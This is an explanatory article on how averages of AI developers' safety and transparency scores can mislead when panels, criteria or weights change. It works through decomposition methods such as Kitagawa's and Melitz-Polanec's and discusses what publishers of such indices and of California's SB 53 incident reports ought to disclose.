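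Real user data cover fewer companies. Emarketer's forecast of American users in 2026 includes only ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Weighted by those figures in both years, the average for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fell by 10.1 points, compared with 8.3 when the three companies count equally. Because the weights are the same in both years, none of the 10.1-point drop comes from users switching products.

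User counts probably give IBM and Writer too little weight, because many people use their models through an employer's software. Both companies also told the researchers that they lack information about how heavily their customers use the models. An analyst interested in business use could reach the opposite conclusion about the trend, because the matched average would have risen if the four business-focused companies had more than about 67% of the weight.

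### Who fills in the form

The average rose from 37 to 58 in 2024, and changes to the panel of companies added only about 2 of those 21 points. The eight companies that appeared in both of the first two editions gained 19 points on average. Cohere and Inflection, which left, had averaged about 28, and the six newcomers averaged 57.5, about a point below the returning companies.

Most of the rise came from a new way of gathering information. In 2023 the researchers searched the internet for what each company had published. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for each, but asked companies to report on every indicator themselves. Companies could include previously unpublished information, which then became public. Bommasani and colleagues found that these new disclosures added 14.2 points to the average.

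AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 75 in about half a year for the same model, Jurassic-2. About half of the 75 points came from new information, including the carbon emissions from training the model. The gain was real because the public learned more about Jurassic-2. But the company released much of that information in response to a questionnaire, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate the gain as if companies had begun to publish more on their own initiative.

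Some of the improvement also came from developers saying that an issue didn't apply to them. The average score on data labour (the people who write or label training data) rose from 17% to 50% of the available points. Three developers earned points by stating that they used no outside data labour. The other 11 averaged 36%.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to write reports, down from 74%. The researchers wrote the reports for Anthropic, Mistral and all four newcomers. These six companies averaged 25, while the seven that wrote their own reports averaged 54.

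It is impossible to say exactly how much of the 8.5 points from new entrants reflects the entrants themselves, because some of it may come from the way their reports were prepared. None of them wrote its own report, and on 59% of the indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that did so scored. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024, and it lost all 15 of its points on those topics when the researchers wrote the report instead.

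Companies that don't fill in the form also seem to be less open in general. Wan and colleagues compared companies on six indicators that depend on something necessarily public, such as a model's weights or its terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the rest averaged 3.5. That gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in overall scores, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

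The researchers used an AI agent to help search for information on the six companies without reports of their own. For each company, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators, though not all of it would have earned points. The 2025 method therefore probably gave these companies higher scores than the 2023 method would have.

The reporting rules may affect the average most by determining which companies get a score. In 2024 the researchers scored only companies that submitted a report. Five of the 19 they contacted didn't, including xAI. If those five had averaged 25, as the companies without their own reports did in 2025, the 2024 average would have been about 49 instead of 58. If the researchers had applied the 2024 rule in 2025, they would have published an average of 54 for seven companies, 4 points lower than in 2024.

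That smaller fall would also have been misleading, because under the 2024 rule a secretive company can improve the industry's average by refusing to take part. It seems better to score companies that refuse, but the average will appear to fall in the first year. Publishing separate averages for the two kinds of report would help readers see why.

### Rewritten criteria

The 2025 edition still has 100 indicators, but only 9 are unchanged. Another 55 are new, and the researchers made the remaining 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones.

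Many of the changes made points harder to earn. Under the old criteria, a company could get a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained into the model after the initial training. To get credit for an evaluation that outsiders can reproduce, it must release the code and prompts.

Other changes made points easier to earn. A company now has to name only its five largest sources of each type of data instead of all of them. It can also earn a point for information it doesn't have, such as the energy used by a rented data centre, if it says so and names the supplier that has it. The new criteria look stricter overall, but nobody has measured by how much.

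Changes in the gaps between companies are more reliable than the change in the average. Suppose the new criteria lowered every company's score by the same unknown amount, d. The average change of −6.1 would include −d, but d would cancel out of any comparison between two companies. IBM's lead over Meta grew from 4 points in 2024 to 64 in 2025, and that 60-point increase wouldn't depend on d.

The assumption that the changed criteria affect every company equally is unlikely to be exactly true. New questions about whistleblower protection or water use will suit some companies better than others. For the first time, the researchers also gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer to each question. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of those examples, so part of its 31-point gain may come from following the instructions well.

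### Repairing a broken series

The most direct fix is to rescore the old evidence on the new criteria. The researchers published the companies' 2024 reports, so someone could check which old answers meet the new standards. But nobody asked companies in 2024 about the topics of the 55 new indicators. If each missing answer counted as a failure, no company could score above 45 for 2024, and the 2025 scores would look like a large improvement.

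Scoring companies on both sets of criteria in the year of the change would work better. For example, if the nine companies' disclosures in 2025 had averaged 52 on the old criteria, then 3.3 points of the matched fall would reflect what companies disclosed and 2.8 would reflect the new criteria. But this would have meant sending companies up to 191 different questions, when one had already declined because its team was too busy.

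A second option is to calculate scores only from indicators that stayed the same. This keeps the measure constant but leaves few indicators. With nine, a company that stops making one disclosure loses 11 points on a scale of 100, and the average across nine companies falls by 1.2. The unchanged indicators may also be unrepresentative, since they exclude every topic the researchers thought needed a better question. Wan and colleagues used the nine to compare what companies wrote from year to year, which is probably a better use of so few indicators than averaging them.

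The third option is to report a break in the series, starting a new one in 2025 and calculating no change across the gap. This doesn't recover the lost comparison, but it requires no guesses. Bommasani and colleagues point to the Human Development Index, a ranking of countries. Its publishers changed the method several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely in response to academic criticism, and it has remained popular and trusted.

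In *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the index's 2025 results, Stanford HAI asks readers to keep the new criteria in mind but gives the fall from 58 to 40 in the same sentence. It rounds 40.69 down to 40, so the fall looks like 18 points instead of 17. Wan and colleagues list changes in indicators, companies, reporting methods and disclosures as possible sources of the decline, and they control for the change of companies by comparing the nine that stayed.

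Keeping the old criteria would have made scores easier to compare over time, but the index would have measured less and less of what matters. Most companies already met many of the old indicators in 2024, and they could earn some points for information that was no use to anyone.

### The researchers' explanation for the decline

The researchers believe that companies did become less transparent, because several stopped disclosing information in 2025 that they had disclosed in 2024. Neither the new panel nor the new criteria could have caused that change.

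| | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, or word fragments); computing power, energy and emissions from training | None of these |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure as its computing provider; a detailed account of how it enforces its usage rules | No provider; a much thinner account of enforcement |
| Meta | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips used in training; categories of behaviour its model should avoid | The type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips; no such categories |
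| Amazon | How it tells customers about new versions of a model | No versioning policy for its newer models |
| Mistral | The weights of its flagship model, which anyone could download | A flagship model with closed weights |

These examples show that some disclosures lapsed, but they can't explain the size of the fall, because each indicator is worth one point and the researchers chose the examples to illustrate regression. They also don't all show a company becoming more secretive about the same product. The index scores each company on its flagship model, and Mistral's changed from Mistral 7B to Medium 3.

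Stanford HAI connects two of the lower scores to specific events. Meta didn't publish a technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 late, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Meta's omission fits its 29-point fall well. Google lost only 6 points, which moderately stricter criteria could explain without any change in its behaviour.

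Wan and colleagues say the lapses fit the field's shift from research to a commercial market. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to hide their training data, and computing power has become a competitive advantage. The companies' answers support this. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators, and Google cited trade secrets and the risk that competitors could reverse-engineer its models.

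Commercial pressure can't be the only explanation, because IBM earned all 34 points for data, computing power and other inputs in the same legal climate. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. The range of scores, from 14 to 95, is consistent with that, but IBM's choice also depends on its market. It advertises trustworthiness to business customers, who take on some of the risk when they build on its models. Commercial incentives may therefore encourage transparency at some companies and discourage it at others.

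### Mistral joins the AI Safety Index

The same problem appears on a smaller scale in the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute scored eight companies in Winter 2025. In Summer 2026 it added Mistral, which came last.

| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 without Mistral | Summer 2026 with Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Mean | 1.56 | 1.39 | 1.27 |
| Median | 1.15 | 1.10 | 0.88 |

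Calculated from the published scores, the mean fell by 0.28, of which 0.16 comes from the eight companies scored both times and 0.12 from Mistral's arrival. Mistral's arrival affected the median more, lowering it by 0.22 after a fall of only about 0.05 among the original eight. With eight companies, the median was halfway between Meta's 1.32 and Z.ai's 0.88, and adding a ninth at the bottom made Z.ai the middle company. Any newcomer that scored below Z.ai would have had the same effect on the median.

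Changed criteria are a much smaller concern here. The institute kept 35 of its indicators and added two to Current Harms. Even if those two had lowered every company's grade in that domain by 0.3 (the step from a C to a C-), the mean would have fallen by only 0.05. The matched fall of 0.16 is therefore easier to interpret than the 6.1-point change in the transparency index, although changes among the expert reviewers could still explain part of the fall.

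## How to separate change inside developers from change in the mix

A size-weighted average can change because developers' scores changed, because weight shifted between developers, or for both reasons. In 1955 the American sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to measure the two parts separately. Demographers use it, for example, to work out how much of the difference between two death rates comes from one population being older. The method needs only each developer's score and weight at two dates.

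### The split for a fixed panel

One developer contributes its weight times its score, wx, to the combined figure. Let w′ and x′ be the later values, let Δ mean the later value minus the earlier one, and let a bar mean the average over the two dates. Then

w′x′ − wx = w̄Δx + x̄Δw

To check this, write the right side as ½(w + w′)(x′ − x) + ½(x + x′)(w′ − w) and multiply it out. The terms in wx′ and w′x cancel, leaving the left side. Adding up all the developers gives the change in the combined figure:

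ΔA = Σ w̄ᵢΔxᵢ + Σ x̄ᵢΔwᵢ

The first sum is the *within effect*, the part of the change that comes from developers' own scores changing. The second is the *mix effect*, the part that comes from their weights changing.

In a spreadsheet, each developer has a row, starting in row 2. Column B holds its earlier weight, column C its later weight, column D its earlier score and column E its later score.

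1. Check that columns B and C each add up to 1.
2. In F2, enter `=(B2+C2)/2*(E2-D2)` and copy it down. The total of column F is the within effect.
3. In G2, enter `=(D2+E2)/2*(C2-B2)` and copy it down. The total of column G is the mix effect.
4. Calculate the combined figure at each date with SUMPRODUCT. The two totals must add up to the difference.

The next table does this for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose revenue-weighted average rose while both scores fell. The scores are from the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 indexes.

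| | Average weight | Change in score | Within effect | Average score | Change in weight | Mix effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.465 | −0.01 | −0.005 | 2.665 | +0.337 | +0.898 |
| OpenAI | 0.535 | −0.03 | −0.016 | 2.295 | −0.337 | −0.773 |
| Total | | | −0.021 | | | +0.125 |

The within effect is about −0.02 and the mix effect about +0.12, which add up to the rise of 0.10. The result doesn't depend much on the exact revenue figures. Sacra's *OpenAI* (2026), a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives OpenAI's annualized revenue for 2025 as $20 billion instead of $21.4 billion. With the lower figure, the mix effect is still 0.12.

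Any developer that loses weight has a negative entry in the last column, however bad its score, so OpenAI's −0.773 doesn't mean that its loss of weight pulled the average down. Subtracting the same reference score from every developer's average score fixes this without changing the total, because the changes in weight add up to zero. If the reference is 2.47, the average of the two combined figures, Anthropic's entry becomes +0.066 and OpenAI's becomes +0.059. Both are positive because the better-scoring developer gained weight and the worse-scoring one lost it.

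A Simpson's reversal occurs when every developer's score moves in the same direction, but the mix effect has the opposite sign to the within effect and is larger in magnitude. Both conditions hold here.

Opposing changes at different developers can mask each other in the within effect, so the separate entries in column F are worth checking as well as their total.

### Which date's weights to use

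Kitagawa's split uses the average of the earlier and later weights, but an analyst could use either date's weights alone. Price statisticians face the same choice when what people buy changes. A *Laspeyres* index uses the first period's basket of goods for both dates, and a *Paasche* index uses the last period's. A *chained* index updates the basket at each step and links the steps.

The choice can change the sign of the within effect. In this example, the hypothetical developers Alpha and Beta have the same opening and closing scores as before, but users now move to Alpha.

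| | First date | Middle date | Last date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha's share of users | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Alpha's score | 60 | 62 | 70 |
| Beta's score | 40 | 38 | 34 |
| User-weighted average | 44 | 50 | 55.6 |

The average rises by 11.6 points. The next table splits that rise in four ways.

| Weights for the within effect | Within effect | Mix effect |
|---|---|---|
| First date (Laspeyres) | −2.8 | +14.4 |
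| Last date (Paasche) | +3.6 | +8.0 |
| Average of first and last (Kitagawa) | +0.4 | +11.2 |
| Chained, with Kitagawa's split for each step | +2.0 | +9.6 |

Beta's decline matters most under the first date's weights, because Beta had 80% of the users then, while Alpha's improvement matters most under the last date's weights. The chained within effect is closer to the Paasche one because most users had moved by the middle date, before most of the change in scores happened.

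First-date weights suit a target set in advance, because a publisher can announce them before it knows the scores and so can't choose weights to make the result look better. Readers can also use them to see whether practices improved for the customers developers had at the start. But they go out of date quickly in a fast-growing industry. A series that kept the revenue weights from the end of 2025 would still give Anthropic 30% of the weight in the middle of 2026, when it had 63% of the two companies' revenue.

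Last-date weights are better for showing whether the products people use today have become safer. But each new edition changes the weights for all earlier years, so a rise published for one year can become a fall in a later edition.

For a single comparison between two dates, averaged weights seem the best default. They treat the dates alike, so swapping the dates changes only the signs of the effects. They also make the within and mix effects add up to the total change. Using first-date weights for the within effect and first-date scores for the mix effect would leave a third term, ΣΔwᵢΔxᵢ, which is 6.4 points in this example.

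A chained series suits several years of data because each step uses recent weights. In *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, Vaupel and Canudas-Romo prove a formula for averages that change continuously and apply it to birth and death rates in several countries. Chaining approaches this formula as the steps get shorter. But it requires weights and scores at every date, and it can drift. Suppose Alpha gains 10 points while it has 60% of users, then loses those 10 points after its share has dropped back to 20%. The chained within effect is 6 − 2 = +4 points, even if every score and share ends up where it started.

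The choice of weights makes little difference for Anthropic and OpenAI because both developers' scores barely changed. The within effect is −0.024 with first-date weights and −0.017 with last-date weights.

### When developers enter or leave

Economists have a similar problem when they measure an industry's productivity. They often average firms' productivity, weighted by market share, but firms open and close between the two dates being compared. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) solves this by comparing the firms that enter or leave with the firms that stay.

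For AI developers, let M and M′ be the matched panel's size-weighted averages at the first and second dates, with the weights rescaled to add up to 1. Let the leavers have total weight d at the first date and average score D, and let the entrants have total weight e at the second date and average score E. The combined figures are then

A = M + d(D − M)

A′ = M′ + e(E − M′)

Subtracting the first from the second gives three terms:

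ΔA = (M′ − M) + e(E − M′) + d(M − D)

The first term is the change in the matched panel. The second is the entry effect, which is positive only if the entrants score better than the developers they join. The third is the exit effect, which is positive only if the leavers scored worse than the developers that stayed.

In this hypothetical example, Lambda leaves and Omega enters.

| | Weight, first date | Score, first date | Weight, second date | Score, second date |
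|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 60% | 60 | 40% | 64 |
| Kappa | 20% | 40 | 40% | 56 |
| Lambda | 20% | 30 | – | – |
| Omega | – | – | 20% | 55 |
| Combined figure | | 50 | | 59 |

Theta and Kappa together have 80% of the weight at each date. Dividing their weights by 0.8 gives 75% and 25% at the first date, and 50% each at the second. Their average therefore rises from 55 to 60, a change of +5. The entry effect is 0.2 × (55 − 60), or −1, and the exit effect is 0.2 × (55 − 30), or +5. These three amounts add up to the total rise of 9.

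Kitagawa's method can then split the matched panel's change. The within effect is 0.625 × 4 + 0.375 × 16, or +8.5. The mix effect is negative, at −3.5, because Theta, which has the higher score, lost weight to Kappa. The overall change consists of +8.5 within, −3.5 mix, −1 entry and +5 exit.

Older methods compare every developer with the same reference value. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001) use the combined figure at the first date, and Griliches and Regev (1995) use the average of the combined figures at both dates.

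| Method | Matched panel | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melitz and Polanec | +5 | −1 | +5 |
| Griliches and Regev | +4 | +0.1 | +4.9 |
| Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan | +4 | +1 | +4 |

Omega scores lower than both Theta and Kappa at the second date, and without it the average would have been 60 instead of 59. Yet the older methods give its entry a positive effect because its score is above a benchmark that includes earlier, lower scores. They therefore count part of the improvement at Theta and Kappa as a benefit of entry.

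Melitz and Polanec found that the choice of method changes the measured effect of new firms on productivity growth. They studied Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, when value added per worker grew by about 50% on a logarithmic scale. New firms were less productive than surviving ones in every year. By Melitz and Polanec's method, entry lowered growth by about 2 percentage points over the five years. By Griliches and Regev's method, entry raised growth by 4 points, and by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's method, it raised growth by 10.

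When scores are falling, the distortion runs in the opposite direction. Melitz and Polanec's formula, with equal weights, gives an entrants' effect of −8.5 points for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Comparing the entrants with the 2024 average instead would give −11.2, because it would attribute to them some of the decline at the companies already in the index.

Melitz and Polanec's entry effect depends on an assumption about where an entrant's customers would otherwise have gone. Removing Omega and rescaling the other weights is equivalent to dividing Omega's users between Theta and Kappa in proportion to those developers' sizes. If all of Omega's users would have gone to Kappa instead, the average without Omega would have been 0.4 × 64 + 0.6 × 56, or 59.2, and Omega's arrival would have lowered it by only 0.2.

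### The Olley–Pakes split

Melitz and Polanec divide the matched panel's change differently from Kitagawa. They follow Olley and Pakes (1996), who wrote an industry's productivity as the unweighted average plus the covariance between market share and productivity. That covariance is the gap between the size-weighted and unweighted averages, A − x̄, given by the earlier formula. The change over time is therefore the change in the unweighted average plus the change in the covariance.

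For Theta and Kappa, the unweighted average rises by 10 and the covariance falls by 5, while Kitagawa's method gives +8.5 and −3.5. Melitz and Polanec interpret the covariance change as the effect of market share moving between firms, and value its direct connection to economic models of how markets divide sales among firms.

For safety scores, the covariance can be misleading because it can change even when no users switch developers. In the original Alpha and Beta example, Alpha had 20% of users at both dates. The unweighted average rose by 2 and the user-weighted average fell by 2.8, so the covariance fell by 4.8, entirely because the larger developer got worse while the smaller one improved. Kitagawa's mix effect is correctly zero, since the mix did not change.

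The Olley–Pakes split needs very little data. An outsider can calculate it from only the unweighted and size-weighted averages for the same developers at two dates, without knowing any developer's score. Where the separate scores and weights are available, it seems better to use Melitz and Polanec's entry and exit effects for developers that join or leave, and Kitagawa's split for those present at both dates.

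### Leaving out each developer in turn

With so few developers, one company can supply nearly all of a change. A simple check is to remove each one, rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1 and calculate the change again. If the weights are fixed, removing developer j gives

(ΔA − wⱼΔxⱼ) ÷ (1 − wⱼ)

The next table does this for the change in the Future of Life Institute's scores between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. The first column of results gives equal weight to the eight companies scored in both editions. The second covers the five with compute estimates and weights them by their compute in December 2025. Both columns use fixed weights, so they contain no mix effect.

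| Company left out | Equal weights, eight companies | Compute weights, five companies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.16 | −0.045 |
| Anthropic | −0.19 | −0.054 |
| OpenAI | −0.18 | −0.051 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.18 | −0.037 |
| Meta | −0.22 | −0.097 |
| xAI | −0.11 | +0.008 |
| Z.ai | −0.15 | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | −0.17 | – |
| DeepSeek | −0.11 | – |

The equally weighted average falls no matter which company is left out. The compute-weighted average falls only if xAI is included, which has just 10% of the weight but lost 0.52 points. Reporting xAI's decline would be more informative than saying that the compute-weighted average fell.

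Removing one company at a time can miss cases where two companies together drive the result. Removing both xAI and DeepSeek shrinks the fall in the equally weighted average from 0.16 to 0.04. These two therefore account for most of the decline across the eight companies, although removing either one alone does not reverse it.

A change that comes mainly from the mix can depend even more on a single developer. Suppose the revenue-weighted average of Anthropic and OpenAI also includes Z.ai and DeepSeek, each with annual revenue of $0.5 billion at the end of 2025 and $1 billion in mid-2026. The average of the four rises by 0.10. Without Anthropic it falls by 0.09, while removing either Z.ai or DeepSeek hardly changes the result.

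### What the split can't show about causes

The within and mix effects are arithmetic and don't explain why scores or weights changed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual on methods of this kind, contrasts them with regression, which estimates how well characteristics predict an outcome. Race might strongly predict whether a person is poor, but if a population's racial composition hardly changes between two years, it can't account for much of the change in the poverty rate. Similarly, a mix effect may be zero because few users switched developers, even if the choice of developer makes a difference to them.

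The within effect also includes changes in indicators, reviewers and survey answers, so a positive one isn't proof that developers became more careful.

One decision can also affect both parts. Suppose a developer skips a round of testing to release a model before its competitors. Its score falls, which lowers the within effect, and it gains customers, which changes the mix. A regulator estimating what would have happened if the developer had done the tests can't assume that its market share would have been the same.

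### Whether a mix effect counts as progress

For rates of harm, the mix effect is as real a change as the within effect, and removing it would be a mistake. In the earlier example, two chatbots each cut their rate of dangerous answers, but the pooled rate rose. The within effect was −0.4 per million conversations and the mix effect was +2.3. Across the second year's 1,500 million conversations, that mix effect amounts to about 3,400 dangerous answers. A publisher who removed it would report an improvement while users received many more dangerous answers per conversation.

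The same reasoning applies when the mix improves. Someone who switches to a chatbot that gives fewer dangerous answers is safer, even if neither developer changed anything. Economists likewise count a shift in market share towards more productive firms as real productivity growth. Melitz and Polanec attribute about 12 percentage points of Slovenia's productivity growth, a quarter of the total, to such shifts among surviving firms.

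However, the analogy with productivity is weaker for safety grades. When workers move to firms that produce more per worker, the country produces more goods, but a rise of 0.12 grade points can't be converted into a number of harms avoided.

A developer's weight in the average can also grow without customers switching from another developer. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). OpenAI's revenue also grew, but more slowly. At annual rates, the two companies' combined revenue rose from about $30 billion at the end of 2025 to $73 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so much of the shift towards Anthropic must be new spending rather than customers leaving OpenAI. A business that starts using AI takes on a new risk even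 if it chooses the better-scoring developer, so the average score can rise while total harm also rises.

Another objection is that a gain from a change in the mix is easy to lose. Bloomberg attributes OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter of 2026 partly to aggressive price cuts. If such cuts returned the two companies to their revenue shares at the end of 2025, the average would fall by 0.13 even if neither score changed. The objection isn't decisive, because companies can also reverse improvements in their own practices, as several did with their pledges to pause.

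The mix effect belongs in a claim about the risks that users face, but not in one about whether developers have become more careful. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the +0.12 is weak evidence even about users, because it measures where money went. TheWrap reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months. A customer of that size might have thousands of employees who use Claude occasionally or a few programmers who run it all day.

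## What a published combined figure should disclose

A reader can separate within-developer effects from mix effects only if the publisher gives every developer's score and weight at both dates. AI safety publications vary widely in how much of this data they provide.

### Current practice

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 scorecard discloses each company's overall score to two decimal places, its six domain grades and its previous overall grade, but not an industry average. It gives the previous results only as letters, which can mislead. OpenAI has a downward arrow because a fall of 0.03 points took it from a C+ to a C, while Google DeepMind fell by 0.07 points and has no arrow.

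The Foundation Model Transparency Index leads with an average but also gives each company's score and discusses what changed between editions. Later accounts left out much of this. Stanford HAI's announcement mentions the new criteria and the four new companies, but not the five that left. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, gives the average's fall from 58 to 40 in a chapter's highlights and again in its section on transparency, but neither passage mentions that the panel and criteria changed. The section lists all 13 scores for 2025 but no company's score for 2024, so readers can't compare the same companies over time.

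People often repeat a figure without its caveats, so the most important caveats belong in the same sentence as the figure. For example, a publisher could write, "Under largely rewritten criteria, the average fell from 58 to 41 overall, and from 55 to 49 among the nine companies scored in both years."

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, discloses much less. It summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems without naming the model or company behind any result. The institute says it wants to illustrate broad trends, not compare developers.

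The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. Universal jailbreaks are techniques that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. The expert needed 10 minutes with one model and more than 7 hours with another, and the two were released six months apart. If one developer made both models, its safeguards improved, but if two developers did, the gap may partly reflect a lasting difference between them. Readers can't tell which explanation is right, and AISI found that recent models from different providers vary greatly on this test. It also warns that progress on safeguards can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems it measures.

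Many of the report's charts also show only the best result so far, so their lines can never fall. This is useful for showing what the most capable model can do, but a line for safeguards would stay flat even if every developer's safeguards got worse.

AISI does name models in other publications. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. But naming the models with the weakest safeguards is more sensitive than naming models in capability results like these, because it would show attackers which models to try first.

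### California's incident reports

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, will soon create another source of anonymized data. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the legal text on Counsel Stack, from 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to CalMatters (2025), it won't identify the models involved.

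The individual incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't use them to check the totals. The office may pass the reports to the Legislature and the Governor.

The section of the law that requires the annual report doesn't specify which figures the report must contain, so a count of incidents might be enough. The office also can't calculate a rate from the information its form must request, which covers the date, a description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not how much people used the model.

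The set of developers behind the count can change too. If the office designates an equivalent federal standard, a developer may comply by meeting it, and that standard doesn't have to require reports to California. If a large developer took this route, California's count could fall even if the number of incidents didn't.

### Arguments over anonymity

One argument for anonymity is that developers will cooperate more. AISI sometimes receives models before their public release, and the British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says AISI's findings help companies strengthen their safeguards. A company might share less if every poor result made the news. Before the Trends Report, AISI had mainly shared its results with government and AI companies, so even anonymous results gave the public more information than it had before.

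The evidence on cooperation is mixed. The Future of Life Institute names all nine companies, and five answered its latest survey. Its chair, Max Tegmark, says in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that companies initially showed little or no interest. But the share of companies that agreed to write their own reports for the transparency index fell from 74% to 30% in a year. Neither trend shows that being named affected the companies' decisions.

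The cooperation argument is weaker for SB 53, because the law requires developers to report incidents. They might still describe incidents less candidly if they expected publicity.

The security argument is stronger, but it doesn't cover every result. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but publishing how long an expert took to find it would help them much less once the developer has fixed the flaw. A delay could therefore protect some findings without permanent anonymity.

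Anonymity prevents readers from detecting reversals or masking. Suppose California reports 20 incidents in each of two years. One developer may have gone from 2 incidents to 12 while another went from 18 to 8, but the public would have no reason to ask why either changed.

### Partial remedies

Publishers can reveal more without naming anyone. The table shows what readers would have learned from some anonymous summaries of the eight companies in both the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index. These companies' average fell by 0.16.

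| Anonymous summary | Result | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest scores | 0.98 and 2.67, then 0.47 and 2.66 | Whether anyone improved |
| Number that improved and worsened | 1 and 7 | A fall of 0.01 counts the same as one of 0.55 |
| The same, ignoring changes below 0.1 | 1 improved, 4 worsened, 3 changed little | How large the bigger changes were |
| Gains and losses, each divided by eight | +0.03 and −0.19 | How many companies account for each |

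Readers can identify a Simpson's reversal from the average and the numbers of developers that improved and worsened. They can't do this from within and mix effects published without developers' names, because the within effect can be negative even if some developers improved. The simplest way to reveal masking is to publish gains and losses separately.

Publishing individual scores without names is better still. Stanford HAI reproduces a chart, from a test version of a jailbreak benchmark, that identifies models only by number. Each model has one score for normal use and another after jailbreak attempts, so readers can see that nearly every model got worse, some by a full grade. If each developer kept the same identifying number from one edition to the next, readers could also follow each developer's scores over time.

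Alternatively, a trusted third party could examine the data with developers' names attached and publish its conclusions. It could confirm the arithmetic, state whether the average moved in the opposite direction to a trend the developers shared, and report how much the result depends on any one developer. Its independence would matter. The Future of Life Institute notes that some outside testers of AI models are less independent because developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay them.

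### Why small panels are hard to anonymise

If readers know the scores of all but one of n developers, they can calculate the last one from the unweighted average A:

missing score = nA − sum of the known scores

Suppose an anonymous report gives an average of 55 for four developers, and three of them announce scores of 70, 60 and 50. The fourth must have scored 40 (4 × 55 − 180). With only two developers, each can work out the other's score from the average and its own score.

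A size-weighted average can reveal a dominant developer's approximate score even if no other scores are known. If one developer has 80% of the weight and the average is 60 out of 100, its score must be between 50 and 75. Counts can also reveal individual results. If none of three developers improved, publishing that count reveals the result for all three. For similar reasons, statistical offices commonly withhold totals when very few firms contribute or one firm dominates.

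Other details can identify developers too. AISI plots its results by model release date. These dates are usually public, so a knowledgeable reader can often guess which model a point represents.

Competitors are the most likely to work out which developer is behind an anonymous result, because they know their own results and follow each other closely. In a small panel, anonymity may therefore hide a poor performer's identity from the public but not from its rivals.

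### What to disclose

Each item in the table would have prevented a misreading of a real figure.

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The question the figure answers | The average Summer 2026 safety score is 1.27 for a company picked at random, but 2.46 for a dollar of revenue at the five companies with usable data |
| Each developer's score at both dates | Meta and Z.ai each moved by more than 0.2 points while their average moved by 0.01 |
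| The weights, with their source and date | Anthropic's share of its combined revenue with OpenAI more than doubled in about half a year |
| Who joined and left, and the change for the matched panel | Arrivals and departures account for nearly two thirds of the fall in the average transparency score |
| Changes to the criteria and scorers | Only 9 of the 100 transparency indicators stayed the same in 2025 |
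| The rule for missing data | Counting six unpublished safety frameworks as zeros would cut the average framework score from 19% to 13% |
| The result under at least one other weighting | The average for Anthropic and OpenAI rose when weighted by revenue and fell when unweighted |

If a publisher has room for only a few of these disclosures, developers' scores and weights at both dates are the most useful, because readers can then calculate the matched panel, the within and mix effects and other averages. Readers can't work out the question, the changes to the criteria or the missing-data rule from the numbers, so those need at least a sentence each.

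The missing-data rule needs particular care because every option has a drawback. Leaving out a developer that doesn't respond can reward secrecy. Giving it zero treats unknown practices as bad ones. Carrying forward its previous score assumes that nothing has changed. Estimating its score from similar developers can hide that it refused to answer.

### Sensitivity analysis

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends testing how a combined figure depends on the debatable choices behind it. The analyst lists these choices, such as which indicators to include, how to fill gaps in the data and how to set the weights, with the reasonable options for each. A computer then recalculates the figure many times using different combinations of options. This is more systematic than reporting one alternative weighting,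 which might happen to support the main result.

The spread of the results shows how uncertain the figure is, which the handbook calls uncertainty analysis. Sensitivity analysis then measures how much each choice contributes to that spread. If Y is the result and X is one of the choices, the choice's own contribution is

S = V(E[Y | X]) ÷ V(Y)

To calculate it, the analyst averages the results for each option of X, then divides the variance of those averages by the variance of all the results.

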